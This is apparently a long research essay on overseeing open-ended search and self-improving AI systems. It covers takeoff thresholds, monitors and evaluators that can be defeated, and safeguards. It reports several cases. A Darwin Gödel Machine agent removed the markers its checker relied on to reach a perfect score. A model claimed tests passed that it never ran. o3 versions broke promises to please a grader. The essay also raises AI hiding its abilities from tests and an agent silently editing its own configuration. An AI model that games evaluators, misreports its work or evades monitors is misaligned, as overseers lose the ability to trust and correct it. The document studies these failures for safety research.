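POET gives this argument some support, because it solved obstacle courses on which direct training had failed. If people had tracked only the hardest courses, they might have seen little progress and then a sudden success. Still, neither POET nor the theory of valley crossing gives any reason to expect a jump in general ability. Most recorded leaps each involved a single task or food source. Language models also make long plateaus less likely because they make larger edits.

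There is less reason to expect a single large step from directed self-modification. A system that can predict which changes will help can make each one as soon as it becomes available, so improvements have less chance to build up. Each of AIDE²'s accepted rewrites, for example, added only a little. The stronger argument for a discontinuity from this route is that improvements could become self-sustaining past a threshold, as in Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear reactor.

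The summary's author found this comparison confusing, because AI improvement seems to have no equivalent of the neutrons that are lost. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, offers one: research gets harder as the easy discoveries run out. He defines a reproduction number for improvements:

R = χ × a ÷ σ

Here *a* is how strongly a gain in AI's research ability could raise the productivity of later research, χ is the share of that benefit that survives testing and deployment, and σ is how quickly further progress gets harder. Suppose a 1% gain in ability could make later research 2% more productive, 60% of the benefit survives, and each 1% of progress makes research 1% less productive, so *R* is 0.6 × 2 ÷ 1 = 1.2. Because *R* is above 1, a small extra gain grows from one development cycle to the next, whereas its effects would fade if *R* were below 1.

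Crossing this threshold doesn't produce a sudden jump, because in Burtsev's model the growth rate of an extra gain passes smoothly through zero. This makes the new regime hard to recognise at first. An extra gain can't multiply by more than *R* per development cycle, so the length of the cycle limits how fast it grows. If *R* is 1.2, doubling takes at least 3.8 cycles, which is almost two years for a laboratory with a six-month cycle but less than two days for an agent that rewrites itself every 12 hours. Rising difficulty may also bring *R* back below 1 before the system has gained much.

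The two routes also differ in how much warning people would get. In a blind search, a long plateau is almost no help in predicting when the next gain will come, though people who know what to test may find rare precursors. In directed self-modification, people could in principle estimate *R* before growth becomes obvious. Rapid progress alone doesn't show that *R* has crossed the threshold, because in Burtsev's basic model more staff or computing power can speed up research without changing *R*. METR's estimate of a doubled pace at Anthropic therefore doesn't show whether the threshold has been crossed there.

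Measurements at one company could also miss a threshold that exists only across the industry. Suppose two laboratories each have an *R* of 0.7 from their own improvements, and each gains another 0.4 from the other's. Neither laboratory's progress would amplify itself alone, but together their *R* is 1.1. Published research, shared software and staff who change jobs can carry improvements between laboratories.

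Researchers don't yet have a reliable early warning for either route. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes the dynamics of self-improvement as poorly understood and proposes looking for scaling laws that would predict the rest of a curve from its first few points. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) cautions that gains in an improver over a few generations don't necessarily lead to sustained acceleration. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) uses the same kind of threshold as the feedback equation, an exponent above 1, and notes that historical estimates for software fall short of it without extra feedback, such as AI doing the research.

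A capable system could also deliberately reduce the warning people get. In the late-2021 debate, Yudkowsky suggested that an AI might hide its abilities until it no longer needed to, which would make steady progress look like a plateau followed by a jump. Directed self-modification is more prone to this problem because a system that models its own design may also model the tests it faces. Random mutation involves no planning, but a blind search could still produce an agent that deliberately does badly on tests.

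A combined system could have both kinds of sudden change if its archive turned up a better improver and that improver then made changes in short cycles. Removing either the archive or the editable meta agent made the hyperagents perform worse, so the two components can reinforce each other, but the hyperagents' gains didn't clearly compound. The main uncertainty is how much unexploited improvement such a system could find. Even Christiano, the leading advocate of gradual progress in the debate over takeoff speed, gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

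## How well can people oversee an open-ended search?

If open-ended search is the more likely source of a sudden jump, people have to oversee it without knowing when the next gain will come or what it will be. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) describes this as a tension between creativity and control. People use such a search because it may find things they wouldn't have thought of, so they can't fully predict what it will find.

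Ecoffet and his co-authors distinguish the designer's ideal objective from the explicit incentive that drives the search. Ordinary machine learning usually translates the objective directly into an incentive, for example by rewarding a classifier for accuracy. In an open-ended search, the incentive is more like a guess about which conditions will eventually produce something good. Agents that can learn may also acquire incentives of their own. For example, evolution selected our ancestors for survival and reproduction, and hunger helped with both, but in rich countries obesity and drug addiction now kill more people than starvation does.

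They don't treat every such gap as a failure. Much of what people value, including love, justice and intellectual work, exists because humans don't devote themselves entirely to reproducing. Overseers would therefore have to tell good gaps from bad ones, often after the gaps have appeared.

Biology offers mixed evidence about how far people can steer such processes. Breeders made foxes tame in only 30 generations. Cane toads released in Australia did great ecological damage and had no effect on the problem they were supposed to solve. One difference is that the breeders kept choosing the parents, which nobody could do with the toads once they had spread. Ecoffet and his co-authors suggest measuring predictability directly by copying a search partway through, continuing the copies with different random numbers, and seeing how far they diverge. Blount did much the same with frozen bacteria.

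### Does novelty make oversight fail?

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, argue that unpredictability follows from the definition of open-endedness. They adopt the definition from Hughes and colleagues, under which an observer who stops studying the system will always find some later products harder to predict. They then define the risk of a product *A*, as judged at time *t*, as the harm an observer would expect from it given everything seen so far:

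R(A, t) = expected harm of A, given what the observer knows at time t

A product of an open-ended search passes a safety check if its risk is below some threshold. A later, stranger product may carry a risk above that threshold, so a check made today doesn't show that what the system produces next year will be safe.

This is a good argument against one-off certification, but it doesn't show that oversight must fail. A product can be hard to predict and still be harmless, and the definition doesn't imply that later products are more dangerous. The definition also requires that an observer who keeps studying the system gets better at predicting it. Sheth and colleagues themselves call for continuous evaluation.

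They also expect the causes of a problem to be hard to trace, because small early differences can make two runs diverge. One of their examples is OpenClaw, an AI agent that reportedly scheduled a nightly job to add new instructions to its own configuration file. Nobody noticed the change in its behaviour for two weeks. OpenClaw isn't an open-ended search, so the case mainly shows how long an agent's change to itself can go unnoticed when nobody has to approve it.

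Sheth and colleagues answer three objections:

- Groups of agents may develop cooperative behaviour without outside control. They reply that cooperation in controlled experiments may not last in longer and freer ones.
- Open-ended methods can make AI safer by generating varied attacks to test it. They agree, but say the same methods can produce failures outside the conditions anyone has tested.
- Constraints may not work, or may remove what makes the search valuable. They reply that they want early safety analysis, not broad limits on development.

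The last reply is hard to reconcile with their own claim that a system can't maximise speed, novelty and safety together. If that is right, safety will require giving up some speed or novelty. They would decide how much based on the application, with more freedom for art and games than for robotics or drug discovery.

### Good scores for the wrong thing

Researchers have dealt with small versions of this problem for decades. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 first-hand accounts of surprising results, chosen from 90 submitted by researchers in the field. The collection can't show how common such surprises are, and it includes only those that someone noticed.

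In 1994, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of blocks and scored them on their average speed over the ground during ten seconds. He hoped for legs or snake-like movement, but the creatures evolved to be tall and rigid and gained speed by falling over, some with a somersault. The problem was easy to see on a screen, and the remedy was to let each creature settle before measuring its speed.

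Another experiment evolved repairs to faulty programs and scored each program by how closely its output matched a target stored in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly had perfect scores. This would have looked like a capability jump on a graph, but the programs still didn't work. One of them had deleted the target files, and the test gave every program full marks when the files were missing.

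Charles Ofria, one of the researchers behind the Avida experiment, wanted to study how digital organisms cope with frequent mutations, without letting them evolve to replicate faster. His system tested each new mutant in a separate environment and deleted it if it replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs.

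Ofria then varied the inputs to match the normal environment. Certain tasks sped up replication, and the organisms evolved to perform them only some of the time, so some organisms still passed the test. He finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each lineage and removing any organism that outpaced its ancestors. Random mutation had produced behaviour that concealed an ability from a test, although nothing in the system could plan to deceive.

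### The missing markers

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a language model proposes the changes, but one of its agents got a perfect score in much the same way as the program that deleted the target files. Zhang and colleagues had given the system the side task of correcting a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the model's input became very long, it sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as ordinary text without using the tool. In one case, it reported that six software tests had passed when it hadn't run any.

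To detect this, the agent's code put markers around every real tool call in the log. A model that imitated a tool call would reproduce the markers in its own text, and a checking function looked for them there. Each agent attempted three coding tasks and received an average score between 0 and 2. It could score above 1 on a task only if the checker found no fake calls. Zhang and colleagues told the agents not to change the markers. They also hid the checking function, because the agents cheated more often when they could see it.

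The system ran for 150 rounds. One agent legitimately scored 1.67. Its ancestors had improved the logging, and later changes included removing fake tool calls from the model's text. Another agent reached a perfect 2.0 after only two changes. It had removed the markers the checker looked for and recorded its tool calls in a different format, so the checker found no markers in the model's text even though the fault was still there.

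Zhang and colleagues report the cheating and print the edit responsible, but they don't explain what made them look. A perfect score after two changes would have been a good reason. They could have used the archive to find the exact edit, which is only a few lines long. Even so, a reviewer who didn't know how the checker worked might have approved the edit, because its code comments describe it as a switch to a "structured format".

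Hiding the checker wasn't enough, because the agent's code wrote the evidence the checker relied on. The target files had the same weakness. To keep an evaluator out of a system's reach, people have to protect the evaluator's inputs as well as its code.

It isn't clear whether the model removed the markers to raise its score or just to tidy the log. Either way, an agent with a perfect score is more likely to become a parent in the search.

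### How an unwanted trait spreads

*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) explains this kind of inheritance with two coding agents that find the same way around a permission check. One uses the workaround once and keeps no record of it. The other saves it as a reusable skill, gets a high score for the task and uses it again in later work. If developers then train a new model on records of that work, the model may learn the workaround, and deleting the saved skill wouldn't remove what the model had learned.

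An equation from evolutionary biology, the Price equation, describes how fast a trait spreads. In its simplest form, where offspring inherit the trait exactly and replace their parents, it is:

change in the trait's share = covariance of offspring number and trait ÷ average number of offspring

Suppose 10% of agents use the shortcut and leave 1.2 offspring each, while the others leave 1. The covariance between using the shortcut and number of offspring is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.018, and the average number of offspring is 1.02, so the share of agents using the shortcut rises by 0.018 / 1.02, or about 1.8 percentage points, in one generation. If the advantage stays the same, the shortcut reaches half the population after about 12 generations and 90% after about 24. An archive that keeps every old agent slows this down, because the older agents can still become parents.

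A trait can spread even if the evaluator doesn't reward it directly. In a toy experiment, *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a table of action probabilities. The reward depended only on the quality of each action. Traits became more common if they tended to accompany high-quality actions and rarer if they tended to accompany low-quality ones. A trait couldn't spread if no available action displayed it.

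Gong and colleagues describe several other ways in which safety can deteriorate over successive updates. An agent's priorities may drift, small errors may build on one another, and false information may enter its memory. Training for new skills may weaken an old safeguard, and an evaluator that learns from earlier winners may reinforce its own blind spots. They caution that the studies they cite don't necessarily show risk accumulating over repeated self-improvement. A fault found in several descendants doesn't prove that they inherited it either, since it may come from something else they share, such as the foundation model. They recommend making security checks part of selection, so that an agent that bypasses a permission can't be selected for finishing the task.

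### Learning to please the grader

Some of the best measurements of an unwanted trait growing during training come from ordinary reinforcement learning. It has a fixed reward, unlike an open-ended search, but both strengthen whatever behaviour scores well. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studies models that do what they believe their grader rewards, even when users or developers want something else. The grader is the automatic process that scores a model's answers. As long as the grader rewards the right things, such a model behaves just like a well-intentioned one, so an ordinary test can't distinguish them.

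The researchers therefore changed what the models believed. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from early and late in a training run that had no safety training, and made two copies of each. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents describing a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty. The other copy's documents reversed those preferences. Stating the preferences in a prompt would have been less reliable, because capable models may recognise it as a test.

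Each copy then faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions also followed the grader's preferences in programming style more closely. The results changed comparatively little when the documents set two other parties, such as users and developers, against each other, so the later versions had become more responsive to graders in particular, not just to any document. In a separate experiment, training another model to cheat on software tests raised its average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 points.

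The effect may depend on the model and how developers train it. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to repeat the study and didn't find the effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. One such attempt on a different model doesn't overturn the o3 result.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij and colleagues, Apollo Research, 2026) presents a mathematical framework for the pressures that make traits more or less common during training. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward. If a model makes 10,000 practice attempts at one task, a trick specific to that task can earn rewards in all of them. If the attempts are split equally among 100 tasks, each such trick can earn rewards in only 100 attempts,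 but working out what the grader rewards can still help in all 10,000.

*Physics of RL*, an earlier post, reached a similar conclusion using a toy model. In the model, enough variety in training could make reward-seeking dominant by the end, even when it was rare at the start.

This matters for open-ended systems because some of them, such as POET, keep inventing new tasks. POET's walkers were far too simple to form beliefs about a grader, but a language model trained on an endless supply of new tasks might form them. The variety that makes the model broadly capable could also teach it to work out how people are judging it.

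### What safeguards can do

Open-ended search also helps oversight in one way, because its archive can record where every surviving design came from. The Darwin Gödel Machine and hyperagent experiments combined such records with several other safeguards.

| Safeguard | Darwin Gödel Machine | Hyperagents | What it doesn't cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Sandbox with limited network access | Sealed containers with no general access to outside networks | Faults in an agent that people later take out and use |
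| Limits on each run | Time and computing resources | Time, memory and computing resources | Harmful edits that run quickly |
| Records | Code changes, test results and ancestry | Code changes, test results, prompts, tool calls and failures | Problems that nobody looks for |
| Fixed search process | Agents can't change the archive or how it chooses parents | In the main experiments, agents can't change parent selection or evaluation | Cheating within the fixed tests |

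The researchers who built the Darwin Gödel Machine found no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour in its agents, and they didn't deploy any of them in real development work. They monitored the agents' performance and code changes and could go back to an earlier version, which gave them a good chance of understanding and reversing a change. But the system tested and stored changes automatically, without waiting for a person's approval, so they had less chance of rejecting a change before new agents built on it.

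In the hyperagent experiments, Zhang and colleagues also kept the final test tasks away from the agents. They point out that this prevents leaks from the final test but doesn't stop agents from gaming the scores that guide the search. They warn that self-improving systems could eventually change much faster than people can audit them.

Keeping the search process fixed is one of the more useful safeguards, but it also limits what the system can improve, so researchers who want faster progress have a reason to give it up. Zhang and colleagues have already run preliminary experiments on automatically improving how the system chooses parents, and they suggest letting future agents change the evaluation too.

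Undoing a change is simplest when each agent has one parent and learns only from its ancestors. People can then remove a faulty agent and all its descendants. But a hyperagent's meta agent can read the whole archive of earlier agents and results, and the Mendel Gödel Machine's agents adapt behaviour from other branches. A bad idea can therefore spread beyond the branch where it began. People would need to trace what each agent had read, as well as its parentage, to find every agent affected.

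### More variants than people can read

A reviewer who spent ten minutes on each edit could read all 80 from the Darwin Gödel Machine's main run in about 13 hours. But Sheth and colleagues note that FunSearch took about a million iterations to find a useful method for packing items into bins. Reviewing all of those iterations at the same rate would take one person more than 80 years of full-time work.

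People who plan to use only one agent can read just the edits that led to it. If a program picked every parent at random from the whole archive, the newest agent would have about 5 ancestors after 80 rounds and about 14 after a million. Real systems favour strong parents, which usually makes the lines of descent longer, but a single line is still a tiny part of a large archive. Reading only that line misses ideas that came from other branches, and it fails if the reviewer doesn't recognise a harmful edit.

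Random checks can help find traits that have already spread. If 10% of agents have an unwanted trait, a random sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one agent with it. If only 1% have it, the chance is 26%. Random checks are therefore least useful when a trait is new, which is also when it is easiest to remove.

Sheth and colleagues suggest screening everything with automatic monitors that need little compute, and passing suspicious cases to people or more capable systems. They also suggest limiting how much a design can change in one step, so that reviewers can keep up. There are theoretical limits to what automatic checkers can establish. A monitor also becomes part of the selection process if the system deletes whatever it flags, because the variants it misses survive and reproduce, as Ofria's organisms did. His final method worked because it tracked how fast each lineage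 replicated. An organism could avoid detection only by replicating more slowly, which would have removed its advantage.

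## Is a system that understands its own design easier or harder to check?

A random mutation comes without an explanation, so reviewers have to work out what it does. A system that changes itself on purpose can give a reason for each change and predict its effect. This helps reviewers if the reason is true and complete.

### What a stated reason is worth

People can test an agent's reason for modifying itself. Take the agent that expected a faster search tool to cut its total running time by 30%. If the total falls by only 5%, the agent's model of itself is wrong somewhere, and a reviewer can tell this without reading any code. If the total falls by 30% but the agent also starts contacting a new server, the reason doesn't explain the extra behaviour, and the reviewer knows where to look. A mutation that happens to cut running time by 30% gives reviewers no prediction to compare with the result.

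A deliberate change may also come with a design document or, in a Gödel machine, a proof. Checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one, because a checker such as Lean only has to confirm that each step follows from earlier ones.

A system that understands its own design may also propose fewer changes to review. At ten minutes each, one person could read all 99 of AIDE²'s proposed rewrites in about 17 hours, far less time than FunSearch's million iterations would take. But AIDE² proposed so few partly because each rewrite took a long time to test, so a system that could skip most of those tests might propose far more.

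### When the reason can't be trusted

An agent's explanation can be honestly mistaken, or true but incomplete. For example, the comments on the Darwin Gödel Machine edit that removed the checker's markers correctly described a new format but didn't mention the effect on the checker. A language model's explanation need not match what led it to make an edit, and a model that has learned what reviewers approve of may write the explanation to suit them.

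A proof avoids some of these problems, but it guarantees only the statement proved, so a proof that a rewrite raises expected utility doesn't help if the utility function omits something people care about. An agent that relies on proofs to approve its own successors also faces the Löbian obstacle.

A system that can model its own design can often model its evaluator too, since it may have access to the evaluator's code, past scores or comments. The late versions of o3 that acted on their beliefs about a grader had learned some of this ability through ordinary training. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes. It also warns that relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, in which case tests of one model would be a poor guide to the next.

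### A candidate that defeats its own gate

Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that no automatic evaluator can accept every true improvement and reject everything else if the candidates can be any program at all. The evaluator, which they call a gate, can be a test suite, a reward model or an AI reviewer, as long as it always finishes and either accepts or rejects a proposed update. An ideal gate would be sound, meaning that it accepts only true improvements, and complete, meaning that it accepts all of them. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a gate that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete.

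Their proof uses a very simple score. A program scores 1 if, when given the input 0, it eventually stops and outputs 1. Otherwise it scores 0. Suppose the current program outputs 0, so its score is 0, and someone claims to have a perfect gate. A candidate can then work like this:

1. It runs the gate on its own code, as a proposed replacement for the current program.
2. If the gate accepts, it outputs 0.
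3. If the gate rejects, it outputs 1.

If the gate accepts this candidate, the candidate scores 0, so the gate has accepted something that isn't an improvement. If the gate rejects it, the candidate scores 1, so the gate has rejected a true improvement. The gate has to do one or the other, so it can't be perfect. A theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene guarantees that a program can refer to its own code in this way.

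The argument works for any score that depends only on what a program does, as long as one program can score higher than another. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that it is close to Rice's theorem, a classic result that no program can decide every interesting question about the behaviour of other programs. Their version adds an explicit candidate that consults the gate and does the opposite of what the gate predicts, behaviour that resembles reward hacking.

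Several obvious repairs fail:

- **Searching instead of judging.** A system might only have to find one improvement in a list of proposals whenever the list contains one. Moser and colleagues prove that no procedure can always do this, even with access to the code that generates the list.
- **Randomness.** Suppose a gate flips coins and gives the wrong answer at most a third of the time. A program could work through every possible sequence of flips and take the more likely answer, which would be a perfect gate without coins. Since no such gate exists, the random one can't exist either.
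- **Secrecy.** Hiding the gate can stop a particular system from building the candidate that defeats it, but the candidate still exists. A system may also learn to predict a hidden gate from its past decisions.
- **Proof.** A gate that demands a proof of improvement can be sound, but it will miss infinitely many true improvements. This puts the Gödel machine's conservatism in precise terms.

The theorem doesn't cover a gate that uses human input, and Moser and colleagues see this as a reason to base some decisions on evidence from outside the automated loop. But a person who sees only the agent's explanation and the test results can still make the same mistakes as an automatic gate.

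The result also concerns the worst case. Every gate has at least one candidate that defeats it, but the proof doesn't show how often real systems would produce one. A gate may work well on nearly everything it receives.

### What time limits restore, and what they miss

The impossibility disappears if the gate scores candidates only on what it can measure. Suppose each candidate has a fixed number of steps to finish, and the gate considers a fixed number of proposals. The gate can then run every proposal up to the limit and return the first one that beats the current program. By the time-limited score, it never accepts a false improvement and always finds a true one if the proposals include one. The self-referential candidate no longer works, because it would have to run the whole gate inside itself, which takes more steps than any candidate is allowed. It therefore runs out of time and scores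 0.

This guarantee covers the measured score, which can move steadily away from the true score. Moser and colleagues construct a chain of updates in which this happens. In a version with ten tasks, the original program solves all ten but takes slightly too long on each. Each update then makes the program faster on one task and breaks it on another.

| Updates accepted | Solved in time (measured score) | Solved too slowly | Not solved | True score |
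|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Each update meets the gate's standard, yet the program ends up solving half as many tasks. No candidate refers to the gate or is designed to deceive anyone. An agent could give an accurate reason for each update, such as "this solves the fourth task within the limit", and a reviewer who checked only that reason would find it true.

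A test with a longer time limit would reveal the loss. Moser and colleagues therefore suggest using a short limit for routine decisions and occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer one. They leave open how fast the scores could diverge if the system adapted to the schedule of longer tests. An archive would also help, because people could go back to the original program once they noticed the problem.

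### Blind variation faces the same gate

The self-referential candidate needs information about the gate. Moser and colleagues note that their construction fails if the system generates candidates with no feedback from the gate, no shared records and no way to model the gate. Random mutation alone meets these conditions. A mutant could contain a working copy of the gate by accident, but the chance would be about 1 in 10³⁰¹ if the copy had to match 1,000 particular bits.

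Selection provides the feedback that mutation lacks. Variants that pass become parents, so a lineage can come to fit the gate even though no individual variant represents it. Like the candidate in the proof, Ofria's digital organisms behaved one way during the test and another way outside it, and they evolved to do so without any intention. The divergence in the ten-task example requires even less, since any search that keeps the higher measured score could follow the same chain.

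A blind search also adapts only to the evaluator it is run against. When Ofria changed the inputs, his organisms had to evolve a new way to pass. A system that understands how people build tests might get past a new one on its first attempt, without producing failed variants that someone could notice.

### A target that is slightly wrong

Lo and Zhao use their model of adaptation to study an evaluator whose target is the wrong behaviour. Search and learning both move the agent towards that target, but natural selection still depends on what works in the real environment. The agent approaches the wrong target exactly as fast as it would approach the right one. Its true regret, the growth it loses by behaving imperfectly, stops falling before it reaches zero.

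The population as a whole can still recover, because a few individuals had the right behaviour from the start and their descendants slowly outgrow the rest. Its long-run recovery rate is twice the regret that remains at the wrong target.

Suppose the best split between the two actions is 60%, as in the earlier worked case, but the evaluator aims for 55%. The other values stay the same. The remaining regret is:

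0.6 × ln(0.6 ÷ 0.55) + 0.4 × ln(0.4 ÷ 0.45) ≈ 0.0051

The population therefore recovers at a rate of about 0.0102 per generation, while the agent approaches 55% at a rate of 0.824, about 80 times as fast. The agent gets close to the wrong target in roughly six generations. The better-suited lineage, which starts as one individual in 10,000, needs around 1,800 generations to make up half the population.

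Generating more variants makes the agent reach the wrong target sooner, up to about 157 times as fast as the population recovers, but doesn't speed up the recovery. A more accurate evaluator leaves a smaller error that takes longer to correct. If the target were 57.5%, the agent would converge about 320 times as fast as the population recovered.

The error does limited harm in this example, since the agent still removes 94% of its original regret. But the error is hard to notice, because real performance improves along with the measured score before stalling. If the evaluator aimed for 65%, the agent would move past the best behaviour and get worse while its measured score kept rising.

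These results assume that the evaluator's error never changes, that nobody corrects it, and that some individuals already have exactly the right behaviour and pass it on unchanged. Without those individuals, the population would never recover. AI development has no automatic equivalent of that lineage, so a laboratory would have to deliberately preserve independent versions and compare them on real outcomes. Lo and Zhao recommend testing improvements against broader measures before keeping them, and limiting or suspending self-improvement if it outpaces people's ability to assess it.

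### Demanding stronger evidence

Some bad updates pass a test by luck. If 1,000 worthless edits each answer 20 yes-or-no questions by guessing, there is a 72% chance that at least one gets 17 or more right, and a system that keeps the highest scorer will keep a lucky one. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, address this by replacing the Gödel machine's proof with a statistical certificate:

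1. The system chooses a candidate by any method it likes.
2. It freezes the candidate, the current version and the scoring rule.
3. It compares the two versions on fresh test cases. It adopts the candidate only if a result that good would be sufficiently unlikely from a candidate that was no better.

The standard gets stricter with each attempt. The designers cap the total risk of error at, say, 5%, and allow attempt number *k* a risk of 5% ÷ [k × (k + 1)]. The limit is 2.5% for the first attempt, 0.83% for the second and 0.045% for the tenth. These amounts never add up to more than 5%, so the chance that the system ever adopts a change that isn't an improvement is at most 5%, however long it runs.

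Small gains are expensive to certify. For one simple version of the test, with scores between 0 and 1, this many comparisons are enough:

(2 ÷ g²) × [√ln(1 ÷ α) + √ln(1 ÷ β)]²

Here *g* is the true gain, α is the risk allotted to the attempt, and β is the acceptable chance of missing the gain. To have a 90% chance of certifying a gain of 0.01, about the size of AIDE²'s average accepted rewrite, the system would need about 236,000 comparisons on its first attempt and 368,000 on its tenth. Certifying a gain of 0.1 would take only about 2,400 on the first attempt. More efficient tests may need fewer comparisons.

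Wu and colleagues tried the method on a program that adjusts the settings of a numerical calculation. When the program adopted every change that passed a quick test, 76.5% of 2,000 runs included at least one change that wasn't an improvement. With certificates, none did, and the final success rate rose from 75.8% to 77.7%, but the program needed almost nine times as many comparisons. An ordinary test that allowed a 5% risk of error on every attempt also made no errors, and it used slightly fewer comparisons than the certificates did. In simulations with noisier results, the shared error budget reduced false acceptances but also lowered final performance, because the system rejected more useful changes.

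They also used certificates when training an image classifier. On 25,000 random draws from a pool of test images, the first candidate was right and its predecessor wrong 3,941 times, and the reverse happened 954 times, so the system adopted the candidate. A second candidate had scored 0.4 percentage points higher than the current version during development. But in this comparison it was right and the current version wrong 401 times, and the reverse happened 405 times, so the system kept the current version.

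A certificate covers only the chosen score, and every update in the ten-task example could receive one. Under this method, the system must also be unable to alter the evaluator, the test data or the record of how much risk it has used, so unlike a Gödel machine, it cannot rewrite everything. If the strength of the evidence from each attempt is limited, the system will accept only a finite number of changes before the rising standard rules out any more.

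### Limiting what the system can become

Another risk is that a system keeps making itself more flexible until it can fit any data, including noise. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) illustrates this with a learner that uses a polynomial to sort points on a line into two classes. A polynomial of degree *d* can reproduce any labels on *d* + 1 points. The learner could therefore use a polynomial of degree 19 to perfectly match coin-flip labels on 20 training points, and still do no better than chance on new points. Each increase in degree may have looked like an improvement because it fit the training data more closely.

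The capacity of a set of predictors is the largest number of points on which it can reproduce every possible labelling. In ordinary learning theory, a learner with limited capacity and enough data can get close to the best predictor available to it, whatever the data look like. Wang and colleagues prove that a self-modifying learner keeps this guarantee if and only if there is a limit on the capacity of everything its rules could lead it to become.

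One proposed rule allows a self-modification only if it meets two conditions. The change must improve performance on separate validation data by a set margin, and it must keep the learner below a capacity limit that depends on the amount of training data. The second condition blocks changes that look good now but would leave the learner unable to generalise.

The proof assumes that the data come from one unchanging source, that the validation data are independent of the training data, and that the system changes one aspect of itself at a time. A coding agent that rewrites its tools and then moves on to new kinds of work breaks at least two of these assumptions. The limit also has to cover all the versions the agent might reach taken together, which would be very hard to calculate for a system built on a language model. Large neural networks can do well on new data even though they are able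 to memorise random labels, so a limit strict enough to give a useful guarantee might exclude the models that laboratories want to improve. Even when the rule works, it shows only that a good score will carry over to similar cases, and the score may still measure the wrong thing.

### Evaluators that evolve

The Red Queen Gödel Machine lets its evaluators evolve alongside the agents, and checks those evaluators against a fixed ground truth. Agents have less time to exploit any one weakness in an evaluator that keeps changing. The ground truth is meant to stop agents and evaluators from drifting together towards a standard no person would accept.

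This protection covers only what the ground truth covers. An evaluator of mathematical proofs that must agree with experts on 500 marked examples may do so and still overrate a kind of proof that isn't among them. Selection will then favour agents that write that kind. If the agents and evaluators use the same foundation model, they may also share its blind spots. For tasks such as choosing a research direction, people may not know the right answer for years, so there is little ground truth.

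### Outside review in practice

Outside reviewers of AI laboratories mostly examine a company's overall case that its systems are safe, rather than each change to them. METR reviewed the part of Anthropic's August risk report on automated research, with access to a private version of the report and other internal data. It agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. These judgements are compatible, because an early warning should come well before serious danger.

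The disagreement was about small differences in an uncertain number. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic publicly described the speed-up of its research as "not yet" a factor of two. In the private version of its report, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the overall figure was higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR's own range for the pace of progress ran from about 1.3 to 3, so nobody could have measured whether the company was above or below two. With a threshold like this, the result depends heavily on who makes the judgement. Anthropic had also revised its threshold for automated AI research since its previous risk report.

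Better tests might reduce the uncertainty, but many existing ones are too easy for current models. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic kept its rating of "low" for this risk but was less confident in it than before, because its best task-based evaluations had saturated. The same commentary notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers against chemical and biological misuse. A fault could last longer in a safeguard that an AI system has rewritten than in one that people designed, as they did these classifiers.

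Outside reviewers have been willing to disagree with Anthropic. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers the February report, concluded that the company hadn't adequately supported its claim that the risk was very low.

Their independence has limits, though. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's November reviews, but METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. METR's assessment of the pace of research includes a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing. Some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

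An October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), had weaker terms. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed publication. It made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. They expect different terms in future. Anthropic's report also contains Claude's review of the misalignment assessment. A model may well find mistakes in such an assessment, but it isn't an independent judge of whether people can trust models like itself.

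### The two routes compared

| | Open-ended search | Directed self-modification |
|---|---|---|
| Legibility | People often have to infer why a variant works | Edits come with reasons, which may be false or incomplete |
| Volume | Up to millions of variants | Dozens of rewrites in recent experiments, but far more code changes in a laboratory |
| Pace | Long plateaus and sudden gains | Steadier gains, but possibly on shorter and shorter cycles |
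| Reversibility | Easy while every variant stays in a sandbox and an archive keeps the old ones | Easy for scaffold edits, harder once a version has helped train its successor |
| Independence of the evaluator | Lineages can adapt to a fixed evaluator over many generations | The system can model the evaluator, and may write some of its code |

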